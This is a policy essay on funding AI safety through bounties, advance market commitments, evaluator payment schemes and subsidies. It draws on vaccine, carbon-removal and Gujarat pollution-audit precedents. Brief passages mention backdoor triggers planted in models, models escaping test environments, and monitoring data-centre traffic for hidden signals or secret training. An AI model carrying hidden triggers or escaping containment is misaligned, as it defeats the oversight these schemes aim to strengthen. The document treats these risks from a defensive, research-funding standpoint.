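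### Who sets the scope, and who might sue

A company that runs its own bounty decides what counts as a flaw, how serious it is and whether someone else reported it first. Anthropic, for instance, has warned that it will probably treat reports of one kind of flaw in its coding tool as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. This is reasonable if the fix is coming, but bounty hunters can't check whether it is. An outside reviewer with access to the internal records would settle such disputes at little cost, since only disputed reports would need review.

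Hunters also take a legal risk, because testing somebody else's system can break its terms of use or the law, even if the purpose is to make it safer. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic's security bounty includes one, but the company alone decides who qualifies, and the programme doesn't cover model behaviour. The promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

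Companies want this discretion because some people who claim to be researchers steal data or demand money for their silence. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting independent parties help decide who is acting in good faith. It also proposed that companies promise not to suspend good-faith researchers' accounts, since a suspension can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit. Neither commitment would burden a company much, so a funder could reasonably make both a condition of contributing to a bounty.

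A funder could also have an independent organisation run the bounty, the design Rethink Priorities liked best. The organisation would define dangerous abilities or behaviours in advance and pay up to $1 million to anyone who got a publicly available model to show them. It would have no product to protect, and could include flaws that companies exclude from their own programmes. Rethink Priorities thought a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time.

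The organisers would still want the developers' consent, to protect hunters and to make sure somebody acts on the reports. Paying strangers to make models do dangerous things also carries a risk. Rethink Priorities considered this risk small for the models of 2023 but expected it to grow as models improved, and recommended reviewing each year whether public testing was still safe.

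## Promising to buy a safety product that does not yet exist

A bounty suits flaws that one person can find in a few days. Some safety products need a company to design them, a factory to make them and customers to install them. A funder can support these with an advance market commitment (AMC), which pays only once customers buy the product.

### The price after the research is done

Suppose a company could develop a device that reports how a data centre uses its AI chips. Development would cost $4 million and have a 50 percent chance of success. Each device would cost $800 to make and be worth $1,600 to the data centre that installs it, and data centres would buy 10,000.

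If the company could charge the full $1,600, success would bring in $8 million after manufacturing costs. That is $4 million on average, just enough to cover the research. But by the time the company discusses prices with its customers, it has already spent the $4 million. It will accept anything above $800 rather than lose the sale, and the customers know it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In a standard model of bargaining, the price comes out at

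*m* + *β* × (*v* − *m*)

where *m* is the cost of making a device, *v* is what it is worth to the buyer, and *β* is the seller's share of the bargaining power. The cost of the research doesn't appear anywhere. If *β* is ¼, which is plausible for a start-up with a few giant customers, the price is $1,000. The company then makes $200 a device, or $2 million if it succeeds and $1 million on average. It sees this coming and never starts.

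A funder can fix this by promising a top-up of *s* on each sale. The company breaks even when

½ × 10,000 × ($200 + *s*) = $4 million

so *s* must be $600, or $6 million for all 10,000 devices. The funder pays nothing if the research fails, so it expects to spend $3 million. In practice it would have to offer somewhat more, since a company won't risk $4 million merely to break even.

Customers can bargain away the top-up too. If they know that each sale earns the company an extra $600, they can bargain for a share of it, and the same formula gives a price of $550. The company then makes $350 a device, which is again too little. The funder therefore has to fix the price of the topped-up devices at $1,000 and forbid rebates.

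Uncertain demand also raises the funder's cost. If sales are equally likely to be 5,000 or 10,000, the top-up has to rise to about $867, and the funder might owe nearly $8.7 million.

### What the promise has to contain

An AMC for the device would have six parts:

| Part | What it is for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Settles which products qualify | Accurate reports, resistance to tampering, no noticeable slowdown |
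| Top-up | Repays the research | $600 a device |
| Quantity cap | Limits what the funder can owe | The first 10,000 devices |
| Guaranteed later price | Protects customers once the top-ups run out | At most $900 from then on |
| Legal commitment | Stops the funder backing out | $6 million held by a third party |
| Market test | Avoids paying for useless products | Data centres pay the $1,000 themselves |

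The legal commitment matters because the funder could also exploit the company once the research is done. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, show that the basic design gives a company no reason to invest if the funder can still spend the money on something else. They suggest that giving the company the right to sue would restore the promise's value.

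A product can meet every written requirement and still be useless for reasons nobody foresaw. For example, a device might fit only chips that data centres have since replaced. The market test guards against this by requiring customers to pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues compare the customer's payment to a kill switch, because the funder owes nothing if nobody will pay it.

A simple top-up may get the device invented without getting it made quickly. A company with no rivals could build a small factory, sell 1,000 devices a year and collect the whole $6 million over ten years. A factory five times as large would collect it in two years, but if the unspent money earns interest for the company, collecting it sooner is worth no more. Kremer and colleagues find that a simple top-up then has no effect on how much capacity a monopolist builds. They propose giving each firm a share of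 the fund in proportion to the annual supply it commits to.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known AMC used that remedy. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder describe the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran it, expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. Firms competed for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. A firm that committed to *X* million doses a year secured *X*/200 of the fund, which it received as a top-up on its first sales.

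GSK and Pfizer each initially committed to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million, and later committed to more. Participating countries paid about $0.20 a dose and donors paid the rest. Countries could take part only if they already reached 70 percent of their children with an older vaccine, which made it more likely that the doses would be used.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The main gap was India, which started only in 2017, in five states. The vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Even at the initial prices, they were extremely cheap, at about $83 per year of healthy life gained.

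Critics complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that here too paying too little is the worse mistake, because a firm that drops out leaves children without a vaccine. If the money saved by paying $2 instead could have bought healthy life elsewhere at $1,000 a year, then a risk of more than 2.5 percent of losing the firms would have made the lower price a mistake. At $150 a year, the funder could have accepted a risk of about 25 percent. Both firms later continued at $2.90, so at least one would probably have joined for less than $3.50.

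The economists apply the same logic to the countries' payments. Abolishing the $0.20 charge would have been worthwhile if it raised the number of children vaccinated by 5 percent, and getting India to join fully would have raised it by about half. Abolishing the charge would also have removed the market test, but that test mattered little for a vaccine whose properties everyone already knew.

### Invention or capacity?

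Popular accounts of this AMC claim too much for it. The vaccines saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but some of those vaccines would have reached poor countries without the AMC. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (Pinsent, 2024), a summary of a guide by Nan Ransohoff, credits the AMC with saving all 700,000 lives and says it accelerated the development and distribution of the vaccines by around five years.

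The five years match Kremer and colleagues' comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer babies would have been immunised against pneumococcus. The comparison measures how fast the vaccines spread, not how fast they were invented, and it rests on a single other vaccine. An assessment for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, called the method "spreadsheet empirics" (*Unjournal Evals*) and pointed to obvious next steps for testing how robust the estimates are.

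There was also little left to invent, because a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already on sale in 2007 and vaccines that covered the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows when the latter would have arrived without it. They have better evidence that the scheme increased manufacturing capacity, since shortages were more severe for the rotavirus vaccine, which it did not cover. The closest thing to an invention prompted by the scheme is a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified in 2019. Gavi had kept back money for latecomers, but the institute also received substantial push funding.

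Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed AMCs in 2004 for distant targets such as a malaria vaccine. Most AI safety products are distant targets too, so the pneumococcal scheme is only indirect evidence that an AMC would produce them. Keeping money back for latecomers would also be riskier. If a second company could enter and take half of the 10,000 sales, the first would expect to recover only $2 million of its $4 million and wouldn't begin.

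### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, is trying an AMC on technology that was much further from ready. It launched in 2022 with $925 million to pay for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. In June 2026 companies including Stripe, Google and Anthropic added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

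By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* page listed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, an average of $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent. That is far more than the 1,716 tons that Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* reported in 2024, when Frontier had contracted for nearly 600,000. Frontier warns that some deliveries may never happen.

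Frontier keeps most of its money if suppliers fail to deliver. It pays in advance only for small early purchases, of roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million. Under its larger contracts, typically $10 million to $50 million, it pays an agreed price only if the supplier delivers. In 2025 these larger contracts made up $254 million of the $264 million it contracted (Frontier's *Annual update 2025*).

Frontier says that about a dozen companies were working on carbon removal in 2022 and that hundreds are now. Some of that growth surely has other causes, since more than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market. But start-ups seem willing to build for a buyer who pays on delivery, even when the technology is immature.

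Frontier's scheme differs from the vaccine AMC in two ways that matter for AI safety. First, its staff have vetted more than 500 companies and negotiate each contract instead of paying a set price to anyone who qualifies, so they do much of a grantmaker's work. Second, it has no market test, because the buyer has no particular use for a ton of buried carbon dioxide. The scheme therefore depends on measurement, and in 2022 no independent registry had rules for measuring permanent removal. Frontier now wants each new deal to have a plausible source of demand after its own contract expires, usually a government policy. A promise to buy 10,000 safety devices has the same weakness if nobody wants more once the promise is fulfilled.

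### When a seller can fake its sales

A market test is only as good as the sales behind it. In *Prizes and Patents*, Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski work out how expensive faking has to be for such rewards to work. Suppose a good product costs *K* to develop, and a firm can make a product look better than it is at a cost of *f* per unit of quality. Let *q* be the lowest quality worth developing. A reward of *K* is just enough for an honest firm, while a firm with a worthless product would have to spend *f* × *q* to pass for one. Rewards alone can therefore work if

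*f* × *q* ≥ *K*

If faking is cheaper than that, a full reward attracts frauds. In the economists' simplest example, the best scheme pays exactly what faking would cost and grants a patent so the firm can earn the rest of *K* from real customers. If faking is free, rewards based on market signals achieve nothing.

If the company secretly buys its own devices through an accomplice, it pays the $1,000 price to itself, collects the top-up and spends $800 making each one. It loses $200 on each fake sale if the top-up is $600, but gains $67 if the top-up is $867, the amount needed when demand is uncertain. It could gain more by selling the same device repeatedly, so the funder should record serial numbers and count only devices that are installed and working. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so almost any top-up makes fake software sales profitable.

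Chari and colleagues name the pneumococcal AMC as a scheme open to this kind of abuse. They suggest a drug company could also bribe a country implicitly, with discounts on antibiotics, to order more vaccine than it needed. Countries paid only $0.20 a dose, which made this more tempting, because a manufacturer could have refunded that amount and still collected at least $3.30 a dose from donors. Surveys of how many children had been vaccinated offered some protection.

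An AI safety product may have only five or ten possible customers, all of them AI companies, and many already do business with the sellers. A chip maker could sell a data centre its reporting devices at the official price, then deduct that amount from the next order of chips. Or suppose a funder pays the seller $100,000 whenever an AI company buys a $50,000 licence for a safety tool. The seller can quietly refund the licence and add $20,000. The AI company then earns $20,000 for installing a tool it never opens, and the seller keeps $80,000.

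The economists admit that their most pessimistic result, which assumes firms can pay unlimited bribes in complete secrecy, is probably too strong. Having few customers also helps the funder, because it can send an engineer to five AI companies every year to see whether anyone uses the tool, which it couldn't do with ten thousand clinics. It could also require buyers and sellers to disclose all their other dealings, and spread the top-up over several years of continued use.

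### Devices for data centres

In the most developed AI proposal, Oscar Delaney suggests an advance market commitment (AMC) for a set number of devices that would restrict existing data centres to running AI models rather than training them. The nearest technology is the network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. A tap doesn't restrict anything by itself, but training a large model requires heavy traffic between chips, so a record of that traffic could expose secret training.

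Engineers can already write much of the specification. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* requires that no traffic can bypass the taps, and that each tap timestamps the data and signs a hash, a short code that identifies the data. The taps should cost less than 5 percent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) adds an architecture for a gateway that would also remove hidden signals from traffic entering or leaving the building.

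Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 percent of the facility's price, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion facility. Optical taps on the much busier internal links would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $2 million to $15 million. It isn't yet clear whether splitting the light in these cables leaves a strong enough signal, or how quickly factories could produce the equipment. An advance market commitment could cover the edge taps fairly soon, but a funder should wait for a pilot before specifying the internal ones.

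The specification should describe what the device must do and leave the choice of components to the firms. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms will lobby for requirements that favour their own approach and exclude rivals. Some chips communicate over copper wires, and tapping those requires the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. If the specification required copper taps, one of those companies could control who wins.

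It is much less clear who would buy the devices. No data centre has a commercial reason to stop itself from training models. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple see demand for related products, since customers would like proof that they are getting the model they pay for, and data centres would like to prove that they keep data confidential. But a device could provide both kinds of proof without restricting training.

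Customers would buy the restriction mainly if governments required it. Semafor reports that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, recommends a path that depends on decisive action by the United States and China, including a temporary pause in frontier research. If the chance of such action is 20 percent, the company in the example has only a 10 percent chance of both succeeding and finding customers. The top-up would have to rise from $600 to $3,800 a device, or $38 million in total. The funder would still expect to pay only $3.8 million, but few companies would accept a 90 percent chance of losing $4 million. A top-up nearly five times the manufacturing cost would also invite fraud.

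It would be better to pay for the research through a grant or a prize and use the AMC for production. As in the vaccine scheme, the funder could reward companies for committing to supply, say, 5,000 devices within six months of an agreement. Speed would matter because, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), some agreements would need major investments in developing and installing new equipment before anyone could verify them. The Institute for Progress also wants government and industry to build one fully verifiable data centre. That would provide a first customer without a treaty, but little demand beyond that.

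### Tools for auditors and tools for looking inside models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that good audits of the most advanced AI systems would give companies and customers more confidence to use them. Auditors will need software, some of which is easy to specify. For example, a funder could ask for a tool that lets an outsider run tests on a model without being able to copy it, and could hire hackers to check that the tool works. A tool that "finds dangerous flaws" is a much worse target because, like any safety score, that standard is easy to game.

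The market test may do harm here. Unlike a hospital that buys a bad vaccine, an AI company that buys a lenient audit tool benefits from the purchase. If the funder subsidises whichever tools the companies choose, its money will go to the ones that find the fewest flaws. Purchases should count towards the subsidy only when the buyer is someone who would lose from a missed flaw, such as an insurer or a government agency about to rely on the system.

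The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends AMCs, among other instruments, for interpretability research. It also recommends that agencies act as first buyers of interpretability tools and prefer AI systems that people can understand. However, it says that standard measures of interpretability may be premature, and an AMC needs such a measure. A military agency might well pay for a tool that explains why a model recommended a target, but nobody can yet specify how to check whether its explanations are true or merely plausible.

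Narrower tools are more promising. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger that Jane Street had planted in a model. Because the flaw was planted, success was easy to check. A funder could specify a tool that finds such triggers in models of a given size on a fixed computing budget, and agencies could use it to screen models they download. Delaney cautions that the field changes direction so quickly that a prize for a particular approach may look irrelevant within a year. An AMC has to last long enough for a company to develop and sell a product, so a funder should specify the triggers to be found and leave the method open.

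## Paying evaluators without buying their verdicts

An AI company has the same reason to prefer a lenient evaluator as it has to prefer a lenient audit tool. Regulators, customers and insurers would rather have a careful test, but they can't easily tell it from a superficial one, because both usually end in a clean report.

Suppose one AI model in five has a serious flaw. A careful evaluation costs $400,000 and always finds the flaw, while a superficial evaluation costs $100,000 and never does. The careful evaluator issues a clean report four times in five and the superficial one every time, so a single clean report is weak evidence of which evaluator wrote it. If the developer pays a fee of $500,000 either way, the superficial evaluator makes four times the profit and never upsets a client. It could also cut its fee to $200,000 and still make as much as the careful evaluator, who would go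 out of business at that price.

Even when the fee is agreed in advance, an evaluator has a reason to please the developer, who still decides whom to hire next time. Other ties can matter as much as the fee. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) mention evaluators who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there. They also cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

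### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report.

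Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

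The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, picked at random, the economists changed four things:

1. *Assignment.* They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. *Payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which the economists had raised for the study. This covered the cost of honest work and left a small profit.
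3. *Back-checks.* Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

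The accuracy score was the average gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, across six water pollutants and three air pollutants. As the formula is written, a reading that is too high for one pollutant can cancel out one that is too low for another. Anyone who copies the scheme should instead average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction.

The economists also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low reading would have attracted more attention. The new arrangements reduced the chance of a false pass by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

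Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The difference therefore isn't explained by better auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

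Because the economists introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy pay had a separate effect. Generous pay alone probably wasn't the reason, since honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant and the new fee was only about 21,000 higher than the old average. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if there are no back-checks, an auditor with a reputation for leniency still gets the most work if assignment isn't random, and an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them.

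### What an AI scheme could copy

| In Gujarat | For AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The funder draws an evaluator from a list of qualified ones | Few evaluators have the skills, and some have ties to the company |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The same, whatever the verdict | Somebody has to fill the pool |
| Back-checks on 20 percent of readings | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests on a frozen copy of the model | Two careful teams may disagree |
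| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for findings that hold up | The truth may take years to come out |
| A regulator that punishes bad results | A law, an insurer or a big customer that acts on the report | Often there is none |

The flat fee is the easiest part to copy and back-checks are probably the hardest. Two technicians measuring the same chimney should get about the same number, but teams testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may get different answers because one tried harder or had a better idea.

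A funder can test evaluators on planted flaws, where it knows the right answer. Suppose the developer hides ten flaws in a copy of its model. An evaluator with an 80 percent chance of finding each one will find at least six of them 97 percent of the time, while one with a 30 percent chance will do so only 5 percent of the time. The planted flaws have to resemble natural ones, and the developer mustn't tell the evaluator what it planted.

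Repeating a test is useless if the developer has seen the questions, and evaluators who test a model through the developer's own service usually reveal their questions to it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators. The evaluators still had to trust Google for parts of the process, but a second team could use the same method to repeat a test without revealing the questions.

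The last row of the table may matter most. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because honest reports could lead to penalties. If nobody acts on a bad report about an AI system, the funder will have paid for information that may not improve safety.

### Payment for catching, payment for not missing

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to show how paying evaluators for each unsafe company they catch can fail. The model has a market in which governments license private inspectors and AI companies must use one. A government can pay inspectors in two ways. Under a "bounty incentive", an inspector earns a payment *g* only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", the inspector gets *g* anyway, but loses it if the government finds that the inspector missed an unsafe company.

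The inspector moves first and chooses between good methods and cheap ones. In the main example, good methods cost 1 unit more and catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while cheap methods catch nobody. The companies see this choice before they decide how carefully to work. Skipping safety gets a product out faster, so some companies always skip it, some never do, and some skip it only if the inspector is using cheap methods. If *g* is 1.2, the inspector's profit is:

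| How companies behave | Bounty, good methods | Bounty, cheap methods | Vigilant, good methods | Vigilant, cheap methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under good methods | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

(The −0.57 comes from a pair of competing companies. The inspector keeps the payment only by catching both, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6.)

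Consider companies that adapt to their inspector. An inspector with good methods frightens them into behaving safely, and so has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the inspector would be collecting a larger sum zero times. It therefore switches to cheap methods and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, the good inspector gets paid even though it catches nobody, while the cheap one loses its payment because companies misbehave and it doesn't notice. Good methods are the better choice whenever

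*g* × (1 − *p*²) > *k*

where *p* is the chance that cheap methods catch an unsafe company and *k* is the extra cost of good methods. In the example *p* is zero and *k* is 1, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 inspectors and 50 companies that gradually copied whoever was doing best. Under bounties, inspectors stopped investing, and companies behaved as they would have without any inspectors. Under vigilant incentives, many inspectors invested and more companies behaved safely, though not all of them. The first row of the table explains the backsliding. Once companies habitually behave safely, an inspector earns 1.2 with cheap methods and only 0.2 with good ones, so standards slip until some company notices.

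In the model, generous payments can also do harm because they keep inspectors investing even where the risk is small and society would prefer companies to move quickly.

The scheme depends on the government finding out what the inspectors missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need to monitor AI companies itself. The table assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only half, a cheap inspector facing adaptable companies keeps its payment half the time, and *g* must exceed 2, rather than 1, for good methods to be worthwhile. Planted flaws would help here too, because the funder always learns whether an evaluator missed one.

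### False alarms

The inspectors in this model never accuse a safe company, but real inspectors might. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties would tempt inspectors to invent or exaggerate violations, particularly when companies are behaving well. Bounty programmes for outsiders limit this by reproducing each reported flaw before they pay, but a judgement that a whole company is unsafe is much harder to reproduce.

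Vigilant incentives have the same weakness, because an inspector who condemns every system never misses anything. An evaluator therefore has to lose something for a false alarm too. Suppose it loses *M* for a missed flaw and *F* for a false alarm, and thinks there is a probability *q* that the system has a serious flaw. Raising the alarm is the cheaper option when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

If *M* is $450,000 and *F* is $50,000, the evaluator will raise the alarm when *q* is above 10 percent. But if only a fifth of missed flaws are discovered, it will do so only when *q* is above 36 percent. To bring the threshold back to 10 percent without changing *M*, the funder would have to reduce *F* to $10,000.

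Few small nonprofits could risk losing $450,000 over one mistake, and Bova and colleagues admit that not many inspectors will enter a business that a single miss could ruin. A gentler version would ask evaluators for probabilities instead of verdicts, score them with something like the Brier score, and use the scores to help set a modest bonus and decide who gets the next job.

### Evaluators inside the companies

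In late 2026, AI companies mostly rely on evaluators' reputations and agreed terms of access, with no formula for accuracy. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, they made voluntary commitments to have an external party assess their safety practices and report to an independent committee of the board.

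Anthropic has published unusually detailed terms for the employee-like access it gave in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This right is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell whether a deletion was harmless or just convenient for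 Anthropic.

Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. If a funder pays for work in the lowest tier, the public may see only the results that Anthropic likes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. This access is much less useful without a right to publish promptly, because a delay can matter as much as a redaction if the report covers a model the company is about to release.

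Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much money can afford to lose a client, but the client can still withdraw access.

Most evaluators have far less. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and an insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company. Employees who donate may want more scrutiny, but they may also own shares whose value depends on the audit, so an evaluator should at least disclose such donations.

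In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving much unreviewed. This is a good reason to treat METR's work as a sample and to let METR choose the sample.

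Working alongside a company's staff can also make evaluators sympathetic to the company. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A funder could pay a second evaluator, who works outside the company, to independently assess a random sample of the same evidence. But only the company can grant access to that evidence.

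A law could require that access. A draft American bill from June 2026 would license verification organisations and require the developers of the most advanced AI to hire one for regular audits, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The title of the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sums up the objection to such schemes. Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were licensed. If developers must pay for audits, the law would do better to let somebody else choose the auditor.

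### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, and contributions would grow with the industry. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators, give them a protected way to report interference, and regularly rotate those who work with a single company.

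Such a fund would apply the main lesson from Gujarat by removing the developer's power to choose a lenient evaluator. Rotation looks less important, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit and still got false reports. The economists' money in Gujarat didn't come from the plants, so they avoided a problem that this fund would face.

Suppose five developers contribute $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million to a fund. If the largest contributor threatens to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a third of its income. That developer could ask for "more constructive" evaluators, and the fund's managers would understand that it wanted better verdicts. A captured fund could also do more damage than a captured evaluator, because an evaluator that loses the fund's business may have no other customers.

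Companies have less influence over a fund that pays evaluators if they are required to contribute, or if they commit several years of money that they can't withdraw. In either case, their representatives should be a minority on the board. The fund could also publish how it picks evaluators, and choose at random from those who qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. It also recommends disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

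Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. That would be quick but would let the companies write the founding rules. A philanthropist could instead pay for the first two years, on condition that developers sign up before they know who will evaluate them.

### Rivals as inspectors

Other AI companies have the staff, computing power and models that independent evaluators lack, and a scheme announced in October 2026 tries to use them. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the charitable organisation SFC's offer of $5 million to $20 million for "independently supervised and peer-assisted" inspections. The investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will also add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million, so the full $20 million requires $10 million from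 others.

The inspections cover dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as the model being stolen or escaping from a test environment. Each inspection involves three parties. An independent, non-governmental supervisor with expertise in AI audits starts the inspection and is mainly responsible for it. A rival AI company works as the supervisor's contractor and supplies experts, computing power and AI. The inspected company agrees to let them in.

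A rival knows where to look because it has probably made the same mistakes. It also has its own reason to take part, since a dangerous model that escapes from one company could harm the others. That reason matters because $20 million alone is unlikely to persuade a company of this size. The money is more useful for paying supervisors, who don't have the companies' resources.

Two companies that inspect each other could agree to go easy on each other. Inspecting in a circle, where A inspects B, B inspects C and C inspects A, would make this harder because nobody could directly repay a favour. A rival might also exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's product, or use the visit to learn its secrets. The supervisor should therefore check every serious finding itself, write the report, and decide what the rival gets to see. It could also plant flaws to test the rival's effort. Payment should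 depend on completing the inspection and on how many of the planted flaws the inspectors found, never on whether the company passed.

### Mathematicians who check AI's work

The $15 million on offer to mathematicians who review AI-produced research raises similar questions. Reviewers have less reason to be lenient if they aren't paid by the company whose model wrote the paper. But a flat fee per paper rewards fast reading, and readers can't tell from "I found no errors" how carefully the reviewer checked.

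At $3,000 a review, $15 million would pay for 5,000 reviews. The funder could use 500 of them on papers in which it has planted an error, and send less work to reviewers who miss it. This costs a tenth of the budget and gives every reviewer a reason to read carefully, since any paper might be a test. Paying extra for each reported error would be worse, because reviewers would fill their reports with misprints. When a computer has already checked the proof, the funder should instead pay reviewers to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper and whether the result is new.

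## Subsidising safety research

Subsidies usually don't depend on results, so they suit research whose outcome nobody can describe in advance. But the money may go to people who would have done the work without it.

### What different subsidies change

If a subsidy covers a share *a* of a project that costs *c*, a company will take the project on when its private value *v* satisfies

*v* > (1 − *a*) × *c*

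The hypothetical test suite would cost its maker $1 million and save it $300,000. A 25 percent tax credit would cut the cost to $750,000, but the company would need a subsidy of more than 70 percent to make the suite worth building. A 25 percent credit changes the decision only for projects that already earn back at least three-quarters of their cost, and these tend to be closest to ordinary product work.

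A grant can cover a project's full cost, but someone has to choose which projects to fund. With a tax credit, companies choose the projects and the government only checks their claims. Matched funding adds to money from other donors. A one-to-one match halves those donors' cost of supporting a project, and their willingness to pay is some evidence that the project is good. Free computing lowers only one cost. It can greatly help a university group that has researchers but no chips, but it does little for a group that can't afford to hire anyone.

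### The price of a new dollar

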